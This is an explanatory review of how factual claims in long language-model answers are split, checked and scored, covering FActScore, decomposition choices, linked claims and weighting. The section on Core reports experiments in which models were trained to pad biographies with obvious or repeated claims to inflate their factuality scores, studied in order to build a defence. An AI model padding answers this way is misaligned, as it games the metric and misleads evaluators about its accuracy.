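# Scoring Linked Claims in Long Answers from Language Models

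## What is being scored when a model writes a long answer?

A long answer from a language model usually contains many factual claims. A short biography may give a nationality, birthplace, career, prize and year of retirement, and some of these can be right while others are wrong. To measure how truthful such an answer is, an evaluator first has to decide whether to score the whole answer, each sentence, or something smaller.

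The choice of what to score matters because the claims in an answer often depend on one another. Suppose an answer credits a scientist with a prize she never won, then adds what the prize was for and where she collected it. An evaluator could count this as one error or three. The two counts give different scores, and across many answers they can also give different error bars.

### Splitting, checking and averaging

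Most evaluations of long answers split the answer into claims, check each claim against evidence, and combine the verdicts, a procedure known as decompose-then-verify. A claim here is any statement that someone can check as true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its standard form in *FACTSCORE*. They asked three systems of the time (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages.

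InstructGPT first split each sentence of a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "Atomic claims" is a better name, since many of them are false. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic claims on average, and a whole biography contained between 26 and 41, depending on the system. Human annotators then corrected the lists, splitting InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the size of an atomic claim is partly subjective even in a biography.

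Other annotators checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The "irrelevant" label included some claims that depended on an unsupported one. Checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, places them before the claim, and asks a language model, called the judge, "True or False?" ChatGPT was the most accurate judge of single claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, so it could make the overall score too high. A weaker judge, combined with a second statistical test, made more mistakes on single claims, but its overall score was often closer to the human one because its mistakes partly cancelled out.

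The last step is an average. For an answer *y* with a list of atomic claims *A*, and a body of evidence *C*, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so *f* is the share of claims that are supported, called factual precision. A model's FActScore is the mean of *f* over the prompts it answered.

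FActScore calculates the percentage of correct claims in each answer, then averages those percentages, so a ten-claim answer counts as much as a forty-claim one. If a model gets 5 of 10 claims right in one answer and 36 of 40 in another, its FActScore is the mean of 50% and 90%, which is 70%. Pooling the claims instead gives 41 of 50, or 82%.

Precision also rewards saying little. An answer with two claims, both true, scores 100%. The usual remedy is a score called F1@K, which Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, write out in full. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* a target number, recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, and

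$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

with a score of zero when *S* is zero. For biographies they set *K* at 32, and the two-claim answer then drops from 100% to about 12%.

The basic pipeline has changed little since. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) still defines it as a model that splits sentences, a search module that fetches evidence for each piece, and a verifier that labels it. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the original with freely available models. All ten systems they re-scored got lower scores but ranked in the same order as in the ChatGPT-judged original. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, instead use the same three stages to estimate how confident one should be in an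 answer without using outside evidence.

Developers also score answers claim by claim. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in an answer that were relevant to the prompt. Another copy of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The main difference from FActScore (2023) is that the checking model also received the original question and the full answer, whereas FActScore's judge received only a single claim and some Wikipedia passages. OpenAI still reported a rate of errors per claim.

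### What the average takes for granted

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of evidence do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there.

Even in biographies, some claims are debatable, and these caused about 70% of the disagreements between annotators. One example is "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but the article credits Alexander Graham Bell with building a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his. Annotators agreed about nine times in ten, so such claims are probably rare in biographies. An answer about the causes of a war would surely contain more of them.

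Giving every claim equal weight is a convention that isn't based on what readers need, so a claim that a programme is a television show counts as much as a claim that someone appeared in it.

Marinescu and colleagues drop the assumption about conflicting evidence. Their system gives each claim and each retrieved passage a probability of being true, and determines how the passages bear on the claim and on one another. In their worked example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and a second contradicts it with probability 0.9, which leaves the claim with a 32% chance of being true. Adding a third passage that doesn't address the claim but contradicts the second passage raises that chance to 59% and reverses the verdict.

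The formula also adds up verdicts one at a time, with no term for pairs of claims, though this property is not on the list. The sum is therefore the same whether two errors are separate mistakes or one mistake stated twice.

### Why not label the sentence, or fail the whole answer?

Splitting answers into claims is laborious, and simpler schemes existed in 2023. One was to score whole sentences, but about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Some researchers labeled these sentences "partly supported." Min and colleagues objected that the definition of partial support can be subjective, so annotators may agree less often.

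Others counted a text as supported only if every piece of it was. This rule is easy to apply, but it loses information. In an example from Min and colleagues, one answer has support for 66.7% of its claims and another for 10.0%, yet both score zero under this rule.

The objection is strong when nearly every answer contains an error, as in 2023. It weakens as models improve, because more answers are then free of errors and the rule can distinguish between models again. The rule also suits users who want to know whether they can rely on an answer without checking it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one.

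In holistic grading, a judge reads the question and the answer, perhaps with some evidence, and gives the whole answer one verdict, which can be a grade on a scale. Because the answer is not split into claims, nothing is lost in splitting, but the verdict does not show where the errors are. Some designs mix the two approaches. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps which people, places and things a sentence explicitly connects. If the map is compact and in one piece, the judge gives the sentence a single verdict. Otherwise, the judge checks the connections one by one, and the sentence fails if any of them is refuted.

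### An invented biography

An example will help with what follows. Mara Lind, the Halden Prize and everything else in it are invented. Asked for a biography of the chemist Mara Lind, a model writes a paragraph that splits into eight claims:

| Label | Claim | True or false | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | She was Swedish | True | – |
| C2 | She was born in Uppsala | True | – |
| C3 | She won the Halden Prize in 1962 | False | – |
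| C4 | The prize was for work on catalysts | False | C3 |
| C5 | She collected it in Oslo | False | C3 |
| C6 | The Halden Prize is a chemistry prize | True | C3 |
| C7 | She taught at Lund | True | – |
| C8 | She retired in 1980 | True | – |

Lind never won the prize in any year. C4, C5 and C6 are in the answer only because C3 is.

### How claims can be linked

C4 and C5 elaborate on C3, so they are dependent claims and C3 is their parent. C6 also depends on C3, but only for its relevance. It is true whatever Lind did, though a biography of someone who never won the Halden Prize would have no reason to mention the prize's field. A claim can also depend on another for its meaning. For example, "she collected it in Oslo" is unclear until the reader knows what "it" was. Decontextualisation means filling such gaps so that a reader can understand and check the claim outside its original text.

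Some claims depend on others more strongly than others do. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) covers rubrics, the lists of criteria a judge uses to grade a model's answers during training, and sorts the links between parent and child criteria by strength. Under a weak prerequisite, the parent supports the child, but the child can still earn or lose some credit by itself. Under a strong prerequisite, the child should count for little if the parent fails. Under an activation link, the parent determines whether the child applies at all. Two criteria are not linked just because they share a topic. In these terms, C3 is a strong prerequisite for C4 and C5 in the biography, and C6 looks most like a case of activation. C2 might be a weak prerequisite for C1, since a birth in Uppsala makes it likely that Lind was Swedish, but she could have been Swedish and born elsewhere.

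Claims can also be linked logically. One claim entails another if it cannot be true while the other is false, and two claims are equivalent if each entails the other. C5 entails that Lind won the prize, because she could not have collected a prize of her own without winning one. Since C3 is false, C5 is false too. C6 entails nothing about Lind, so it is not affected. Marinescu and colleagues compute entailment, contradiction and equivalence automatically, but only between a claim and the evidence or between two pieces of evidence. Their model does not directly link two claims in the same answer.

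A claim that repeats another is the extreme case of a linked claim, and splitting can create repeats that were not in the original text. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their splitter attaches the club to each trophy, which produces four units from three pieces of information. They count the repeated unit once.

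Other links qualify a claim by adding a date, place or condition that limits it. *TriQua* gives the example that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. If a scorer treats this as one claim, an answer with the wrong year gets no credit for anything it said about the population. If the scorer removes the year, the remaining claim is no longer quite what the answer asserted. *TriQua* keeps the core statement and its qualifiers together for checking but scores them as separate units, so the statement earns two units out of three if only the year is wrong.

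C3 includes a year, 1962, and the effect on its child claims depends on which part of C3 is wrong. If Lind had won the prize in 1963, C3 would still be false, but C4 and C5 could both have been true. Marking a parent claim "false" is therefore not enough to determine whether its child claims are false.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can easily remove their conditions. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that said gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. An earlier system extracted the claim about the fall but left out the condition. The paper's annotators judged 12.68% of 451 claims that the same system had extracted from two 2024 models' answers to be incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. The answers came from only 14 prompts, so the exact rate is not very reliable.

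Some information belongs to no single claim. "She left Lund because the laboratory closed" contains the claims that she left and that the laboratory closed, and also that the one caused the other. A splitter that returns only the first two drops the part most likely to be wrong, and no verdict covers it. Order in time can be lost in the same way. C7 and C8 can both be true of someone who stopped teaching at Lund decades before she retired, but an answer that said she taught there until retirement would be wrong. The *VeriFact* annotators looked only for lost relations of time and of cause or condition, and found an average of 1.24 per answer, which is small compared with the 24.5 extracted claims.

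### Errors that go together without a link

Claims can also be right or wrong together without being logically connected. C2 (the birthplace) and C7 (the university) are an example. A model whose training data covered Lind well will tend to get both right, and a model whose training data mentioned her only twice will tend to get both wrong. This statistical correlation appears only when someone compares many answers, whereas the connection between C3 and C5 is visible in a single answer.

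Errors cluster in certain answers partly because of their topics. In the 2023 biographies, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Precision also fell towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because well-documented facts tend to come first and because early errors lead to later ones. Only the second reason involves dependent claims, and either could cause the decline on its own.

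Verdicts can also be linked because they rely on the same evidence. If Lind's Wikipedia page is three lines long, a checker that uses only that page will reject many true claims about her together. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for evidence for 30 unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for three.

The judge's own errors also affect the score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the accuracy that model judges award with the true accuracy on a set of benchmark questions. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and the effect was strongest for models from its own provider or family. Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any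 two judges in a panel of ten, which made the panel about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Both results concern errors across separate questions. A judge with a false belief about Lind would probably misjudge several claims in her biography, but neither study measures that.

When errors cluster in a few answers, fewer answers contain an error, but the error rate per claim stays the same. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 30 claims each, and 60 of the 3,000 claims are wrong, an error rate of 2% per claim. If the errors fall independently, about 45 of the answers will contain at least one. If they come six to an answer, only ten will.

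## How much does the way text is split into claims change the score?

FActScore is an average over a list of claims that a language model extracts from the text, and a different prompt would produce a different list. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much this changes the score. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 language models of the time, and split them into claims in several ways. They used the same judge throughout, so the differences in score come from the splitting.

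### Twelve models and six splitters

Five of the splitters were prompts for the same language model. Three of these prompts came from earlier work, including FActScore's own, and a fourth included a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Wanner and colleagues wrote the fifth, for which they split FActScore's 21 example sentences again by hand until each claim stated one property of one thing or one relation between two things. They took this rule from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and from later work on the logic of sentences about events. The sixth splitter, PredPatt, uses fixed rules to extract claims from the sentence's grammar, and uses a language model only to make them readable.

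DecompScore, a metric for comparing splitters, is the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the sentences they came from. It measures how faithfully and in how much detail a splitter restates each sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

| Splitter | DecompScore | Mean FActScore | Order of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 31.7 | 35.3% | GPT-4 first, ChatGPT second, Alpaca 65B third |
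| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.4 | 35.3% | One pair of neighbours swaps |
| "Split as much as possible" prompt | 32.1 | 34.9% | Same |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 27.1 | 33.8% | Same |
| Russell-style prompt | 42.3 | 33.0% | Same |
| WiCE prompt | 20.0 | 33.0% | Two pairs of neighbours swap |
| PredPatt | 29.2 | 24.1% | GPT-4 falls to third, one pair swaps |

The Russell-style prompt produced more than twice as many usable claims as the WiCE prompt, and both gave a FActScore of 33.0%. Splitting text into more claims can leave the percentage supported unchanged if true and false statements split at about the same rate. But a score that depends on the number of supported claims, such as F1@K, can still change. For a biography with half its claims supported and a target *K* of 32, F1@K is about 38% if the splitter finds 20 claims and 58% if it finds 44.

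PredPatt scored low for a simpler reason. The original sentences did not support 14% of its claims, and some of its output, such as "Rights are civil", was barely a claim.

The order of the models barely changes with the prompt used to split the text. With the WiCE prompt, InstructGPT moves ahead of Alpaca 65B and Vicuna 7B moves ahead of Alpaca 7B, each by less than half a point. With PredPatt, GPT-4 scores below ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, but all three are within 1.2 points of each other.

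Discarding claims that the original sentence does not support changed the models' ranking more than the choice of prompt did. Wanner and colleagues recommend this step because the splitter must have invented such claims. With the FActScore prompt, it raised Vicuna 13B's score from 34.1% to 41.7% and moved it from eighth place to fifth. ChatGPT gained almost eight points, while Alpaca 7B's score stayed the same. This is probably because the data still contained refusals, in which a model apologised for having no information about the person. A refusal gives the splitter nothing to split, so it may invent claims, which lowers the score of the model that refused.

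Wanner and colleagues argue that the best splitter gives the most reliable FActScore, and their own splitter ranks best by DecompScore. But DecompScore is a poor measure of splitter quality because it also rises when claims are repeated. A splitter that wrote every claim twice would double its DecompScore.

### One mistake, counted once or five times

Repetition is common. One GPT-4 sentence in the data, about the mathematician John Nash, mentions his early aptitude for mathematics, his bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and its present name, and the year, 1948.

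The FActScore prompt turns this into nine claims. One is that Nash earned the bachelor's degree, another that he earned the master's, and another that he earned both. Later claims repeat that he earned both and add, in turn, the institute, its new name and the year. Wanner and colleagues object that the verdict on each new detail then depends on everything the claim repeats. If the repeated part is false, the claim fails even when the new detail is right.

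The table shows how much the score would fall if Nash had never earned the master's degree, and how much it would fall if he had earned both degrees but in another year. It assumes that the judge rejects every claim with a false part. The hand-made split is by Wanner and colleagues.

| Splitter | Claims | Score if there was no master's degree | Score if the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 44% (5 false) | 89% (1 false) |
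| WiCE prompt | 4 | 75% (1 false) | 50% (2 false) |
| Split by hand | 12 | 67% (4 false) | 83% (2 false) |

The missing degree lowers the score far more than the wrong year does under the FActScore prompt, but less under the WiCE prompt. Neither result reflects a judgement about which mistake matters more. The wrong year has little effect under the FActScore prompt because the year came last in the sentence, so no later claim repeated it. Such accidental differences may largely cancel out over thousands of sentences, which would explain why the average scores in the first table are so close. They do not cancel out for a single answer, so some evaluators keep only claims that do not overlap.

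### Small claims are harder to check

Making claims smaller can keep one error from being spread over several verdicts, but a small claim may leave out what a judge needs in order to check it. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino. The biography includes the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema", which gets the period wrong by about 60 years.

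| Method | Resulting claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director (true); he worked in 1930s cinema (false); he was highly influential in directing (true) | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director (false); he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director (false); he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s (false) | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker (true); he was an influential director (true); he worked in 1930s cinema (false); he was highly influential in directing (true) | 3 of 4 |

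Decontextualisation replaced "he" with a name, but it also added the decade, which was wrong, and this made all three claims false. Adding the context before splitting avoids this but creates an extra claim, that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. An earlier sentence already contained that claim, so the answer gets credit for it twice.

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) concluded that fully atomic claims are the wrong unit. They proposed "molecular" facts, which should stand on their own with as little added information as possible. Their method prompts a model to list what is ambiguous in a claim and then rewrite the claim to remove the ambiguity.

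In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner and colleagues tried this method on the same 12 sets of biographies, using the Russell-style splitter, which had given an average score of 33.0%. Adding context to the claims after splitting raised the average to 46.0%, and adding it before splitting raised it to 44.6%. A third method, which splits and adds context in one step, let them compare each claim with its rewritten version. The added context changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and 3% from true to false. In roughly half of the changes to true, the rewrite had replaced a pronoun. Much of the gain therefore came from true claims that the judge had rejected because they didn't identify the person they were about. A rewrite can also introduce an error, for instance by naming the wrong person.

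DnDScore, the paper's own proposal, gives the judge the small claim to check and the longer version as context. Scores rose again, to as much as 61.5%. This last increase looks suspicious because the context is the answer's own wording, and a weak judge may accept a claim simply because the context asserts it. The judge here was a small model from 2023. If that happened, inaccurate models should have gained the most, and they did. In the setup with the highest average, showing the judge the context raised the score of Dolly 12B, one of the least accurate models, from 24.1% to 46.5%. GPT-4's score rose only from 64.6% to 73.5% on claims from the same splitter.

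The order of the models was consistent in most of the setups, though the paper describes it as consistent across methods. In this setup, ChatGPT dropped from second place to fourth, and GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B shrank to 0.4 points. Scores for the same biographies had already ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, and without human verdicts to compare them with, nobody can say which score is closest to the truth.

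### How much context is enough?

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, doubt that people can judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. One of their examples is the claim that John Smith supports government regulations. It seems complete, but it omits that Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker might find that he opposes regulating something else and reject the claim, even though the answer had reported his view correctly. Another is the claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount. It seems incomplete, but a checker could hardly pick the wrong court.

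Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test of whether a claim is missing context that matters. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, a search engine finds evidence separately for the original and the rewrite, and a judge gives a verdict on each. The missing context matters if the verdicts differ. They applied the test to four claim extractors, all designed to add context, using answers from Microsoft Copilot. With Google as the search engine, the extractors differed little from one another, with verdicts differing for between 11.5% and 13.0% of claims. Some of these differences in verdict may be noise, because searching twice can produce different evidence for the same claim.

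The extractors differed widely in what they extracted. VeriScore, which keeps only claims it classifies as checkable, supplied about 7,400 claims for the comparison, while the prompt from *DNDSCORE* supplied almost 28,000. VeriScore captured 56% of the checkable details in the text. The *DNDSCORE* prompt captured 92%, but it also captured about 80% of the uncheckable details, and 11% of its claims did not follow from the text. Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built, captured 88% of the checkable details and only 11% of the uncheckable ones, and 99% of its claims followed from the text.

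Unlike the others, Claimify also drops a whole sentence when its meaning is unclear from the context, even if part of it is clear. For example, the statement that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that each company did both or that each did one. Dropping the sentence is fair to a writer whose meaning the checker might get wrong, but it also means that a vague answer faces fewer checks than a precise one.

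### Scoring the core and its qualifiers separately

TriQua (August 2026) tries to combine small units with context by checking a statement together with its qualifiers but scoring them separately. Liu and colleagues tested it on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from 2023, which have human scores. The correlation between TriQua's scores and the human ones was between 0.89 and 0.91, depending on which of five language models did the splitting and checking. On average, the two scores for a biography differed by about 8 percentage points. Scores based on VeriScore's claims, which contain their qualifiers, were slightly worse on both measures. RefChecker, which splits everything into subject, relation and object, sometimes had a slightly higher correlation than TriQua, but its scores were further from the human ones with all five models.

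Liu and colleagues tested the effect of separate scoring by also scoring each core statement and its qualifiers as one claim. This increased the average gap from the human scores by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Removing duplicates helped only a little, since counting repeated units every time they appeared, instead of once, increased the gap by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

A scorer that counts small units has an advantage when it is compared with the human scores, because the 2023 annotators gave verdicts on lists of similarly small atomic claims. The correlations therefore show that TriQua reproduces the annotators' way of counting well, but not whether that is the right way to count.

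Separate scoring can also give credit for a qualifier when its core statement is false. TriQua's judge marks the words that are wrong, and a unit loses credit only if it contains them. In the invented biography, "she won the Halden Prize" would be a core statement and "1962" its qualifier. If the judge marks only the prize as wrong, the answer still earns credit for the year, even though Mara Lind did not win the prize.

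Splitting may not be worthwhile for short claims. Liu and colleagues compared the splitting methods with a judge that read a short claim whole, along with the evidence supplied for it. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of truly positive claims it finds. With the largest model for which they report this comparison, the direct judge scored 86.2 and splitting with TriQua scored 85.9. With a smaller model the gap was wider, 87.6 against 83.5. Splitting makes the check stricter because the whole claim fails if the judge rejects any piece, and each extra piece gives the judge another chance to reject something wrongly. The comparison favours direct checking, though, because the evidence was supplied, and small claims might help most when a system has to search for it.

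### Medical answers

Most of these experiments used biographies, whose sentences are unusually easy to split. Medical advice is harder to split because it is full of conditions, instructions and sympathy. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 300 doctors' replies from the forum r/AskDocs in a more explanatory and sympathetic style, then split the rewritten replies into claims in three ways. One sentence said that if certain tests were rare, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore's prompt extracted the claim "The tests are rare", which the reply had not asserted.

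FActScore's prompt found 28.6 claims per answer, VeriScore 3.9, and MedScore, a prompt written for medical text, 13.6. The scores for the same answers were much further apart than they had been for biographies:

| Splitter | Judged from GPT-4o's own knowledge | Judged against medical texts | Judged against the doctor's original reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 32.0% | 45.3% | 80.9% |
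| MedScore | 70.5% | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 65.2% | 94.4% |

In the first column, changing the splitter changes the score by 50 points. Most of that difference comes from invalid claims, which the splitter should not have produced. Two annotators checked the claims from three of the answers and considered only 14 of the FActScore prompt's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers is a very small sample, but the difference is large. GPT-4o tended to mark invalid claims as false. A judge given the doctor's reply could often find the same words there and accept the invalid claims, which is why the last column varies less.

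VeriScore's high scores are also flattering because Huang and colleagues left answers in which it found no claims out of its average. These made up 15% of the answers. In a second set, written by members of the public on Yahoo! Answers, it found no claims in 54%. MedScore gave the higher scores on that set, so which splitter scores higher depends on the kind of text.

### Is there a correct way to split a sentence?

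Some of the differences described so far come from mistakes, such as inventing a claim or losing a condition, and better models make fewer of them. In 2026, Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. Only one misreported the answer, and 13 needed more context to be understood. But two splitters can both report a text faithfully and still produce different lists of claims, and neither list is obviously wrong.

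Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but one could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, stop much sooner. They treat a claim as too large only if it contains a further clause of certain grammatical kinds, so a pair of nouns such as "Paris and Berlin" stays together. Under that rule, the sentence about the two states would be a single claim.

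*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes another approach, which is to train the splitter partly on whether its claims lead a particular judge to the right verdict. The resulting splitter produced about 8 claims per text on average, compared with 1.7 for another trained system and 22.9 for FActScore's prompt, and its claims led to more accurate verdicts than those of either. This is a sensible way to build a fact-checker, but a drawback of using it to define the correct split is that the answer would change whenever someone replaced the judge.

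Logical atomism, a philosophical view that Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed in the 1910s, holds that splitting statements into simpler ones eventually produces statements that cannot be split further. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein added that these elementary propositions must be logically independent, so the truth or falsity of one does not determine that of any other. Such claims would be ideal for scoring, because no claim could be false merely because another one was.

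The claims "it is red" and "it is blue" are not independent, because a spot that is red all over cannot also be blue all over. Wittgenstein at first expected a deeper analysis to remove the conflict, perhaps by building each colour out of simpler degrees. But saying twice that a shade has one degree of red doesn't say that it has two, since repeating a claim adds nothing. We have to say that it has two degrees and no more, which again rules out three. By 1929 he had accepted that elementary propositions could exclude one another. The same problem arises with any claim that gives a quantity, since it rules out every other quantity, just as a population of 64.5 million cannot also be 70 million.

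Wanner and colleagues, who borrowed their splitting rule from Russell, mention this history and avoid the problem by not requiring claims to be independent. They require only that the sentence assert each claim, so links between claims remain. For example, their hand-made split of a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death includes the claims that he died, that he died in April, that he died on the 29th of a month and that he died in 1980. If he were still alive, all four would be false.

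### The weather argument

Even if the claims were independent, splitting the same text differently could change its score. The philosopher David Miller showed this in the 1970s, in a debate about truthlikeness, or how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Guess A is that it is rainy and windy but not hot. Guess B is that it is not hot, not rainy and not windy. A gets two out of three right and B gets none, so A seems closer to the truth.

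Three other statements can describe the same weather: "it is hot", "it is hot if and only if it is rainy", and "it is hot if and only if it is windy". An "if and only if" statement is true when both halves are true or both are false.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Hot if and only if rainy | Hot if and only if windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guess A | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
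| Guess B | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

On the new list, A is wrong about all three statements and B is right about two. The guesses have not changed, and the judge made no mistakes. Both lists contain three logically independent statements, and neither leaves anything out, because anyone who knows whether it is hot, and whether it is hot if and only if it is rainy, can work out whether it is rainy. A's score fell from 67% to 0% and B's rose from 0% to 67% purely because of the choice of statements.

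The usual reply is that heat, rain and wind are real features of the weather that people can observe separately, while "hot if and only if rainy" is contrived. Miller answered that someone who started with the new statements could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if (hot if and only if rainy)", treating the part in brackets as basic, and would find "rainy" contrived. Logic can't show which vocabulary is better, but people have other reasons to prefer heat and rain, such as what instruments measure and what they need to know before going out. No splitter in use would produce Miller's statements from a weather report.

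Two ordinary ways of splitting answers into claims can rank them differently. Suppose a painter lived from 1920 to 1990. One answer gives the dates 1910 to 1980, and another gives 1910 to 1990. If the claims are the years of birth and death, the first answer gets neither right and the second gets one right. If the claims are the year of birth and the length of life, the first gets one right, because 70 years is correct, and the second gets neither. A length of life is an ordinary fact, so the reply that such reversals depend on contrived facts is weaker here.

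The practical solution is to use one splitter for every model. Differences between models' scores then cannot come from using different splitters, and the evidence from biographies suggests that another reasonable prompt would usually rank the models in nearly the same order. The percentage is still meaningful only for that splitter, so it should not be compared with a percentage from a different one. Even a fixed splitter can treat equivalent answers differently, because the claims it extracts depend on their wording. If one model writes that the painter died in 1980 and another writes that he lived for 70 years, the splitter will extract different claims, even if both answers give the same year of birth and therefore convey the same information.

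## Should repeated, trivial and central claims count the same?

An evaluator who uses one splitter for every model still has to decide how much each claim counts. FActScore counts all claims equally, so a model can raise its score by adding claims that are almost certain to be true, either by stating the obvious or by repeatedly rewording one safe fact. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a biography of Joe Biden can earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

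### Training models to pad

To see how far padding could go, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the older, much weaker GPT-2 to pad their text. They wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles. The obvious style has sentences such as "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style states one fact, such as that Kalki Koechlin is Indian, in twenty different ways. An ordinary Mistral model then imitated the samples for about a thousand other people, which produced enough text for training.

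They then scored biographies of 112 people whom the training had not covered. Core, in the last column, is their remedy.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

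With padding, even GPT-2 scored far higher than an ordinary Mistral. Repetition did not help GPT-2, probably because a model must produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. With repetition, Mistral also scored above 80% when the checker used web search instead of Wikipedia.

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues altered ordinary biographies so that about half of the supported claims became false, then added sentences from the trained models. Fewer than ten of these sentences could raise an altered biography's FActScore above that of the original. With Core, the altered biographies never scored higher than the originals.

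### How Core chooses what to count

Core filters the list of claims before the judge checks it. The evaluator first writes down statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography. Jiang and colleagues used nine, including "is a person", "breathes" and "is famous". A language model then estimates how probable each claim is, given each of these statements. If *H* is the set of trivial statements, the weight of claim *i* is

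$$w_i = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log P(c_i \mid h)\right]$$

A claim that is certain given any one of the statements has a weight of zero, and more surprising claims weigh more. Core then subtracts a small amount from every weight, so trivial claims have negative weights.

The last step is to choose the set of claims with the greatest total weight. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it. The problem is then

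$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if } i \text{ entails } j \text{ or } j \text{ entails } i, \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \le 0$$

Under the first condition, Core can keep only one of two claims if either entails the other. The second limits how many of the splitter's invented claims Core can keep. The evaluator picks a share *p*, and *p*ᵢ equals *p* − 1 if the original text entails claim *i* and *p* if it does not. With *p* at 0.9, nine faithful claims contribute −0.1 each and one invented claim contributes 0.9, so the total is 0, the highest allowed. At least 90% of the kept claims must therefore follow from the text.

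Jiang and colleagues use the astronaut Michael Collins as an example. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation, and the weights are natural logarithms.

| Claim | Probability given the trivial statements | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collins was a pilot | 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| Collins was the command module pilot | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |
| Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

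Each claim entails the ones above it, so Core can keep only one, and it keeps the last. If every claim had the same weight, the three would tie and Core might keep "Collins was a pilot". Weighting by surprise avoids this because a claim can't be more probable than something it entails.

The choice affects the score when part of the chain is wrong. If an answer put Collins on Apollo 12, FActScore would count two true claims and one false one, for a score of 67%. Core would keep only the false claim, for a score of 0%.

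Core also keeps a compound claim whole if the whole weighs more than its two parts together, which happens when the parts are unlikely to be true at the same time. Jiang and colleagues give the example "the coin lands heads and tails". Scoring the parts separately gives 50%, but Core keeps the impossible whole and gives 0%, so a model can't get half marks by listing every possible answer.

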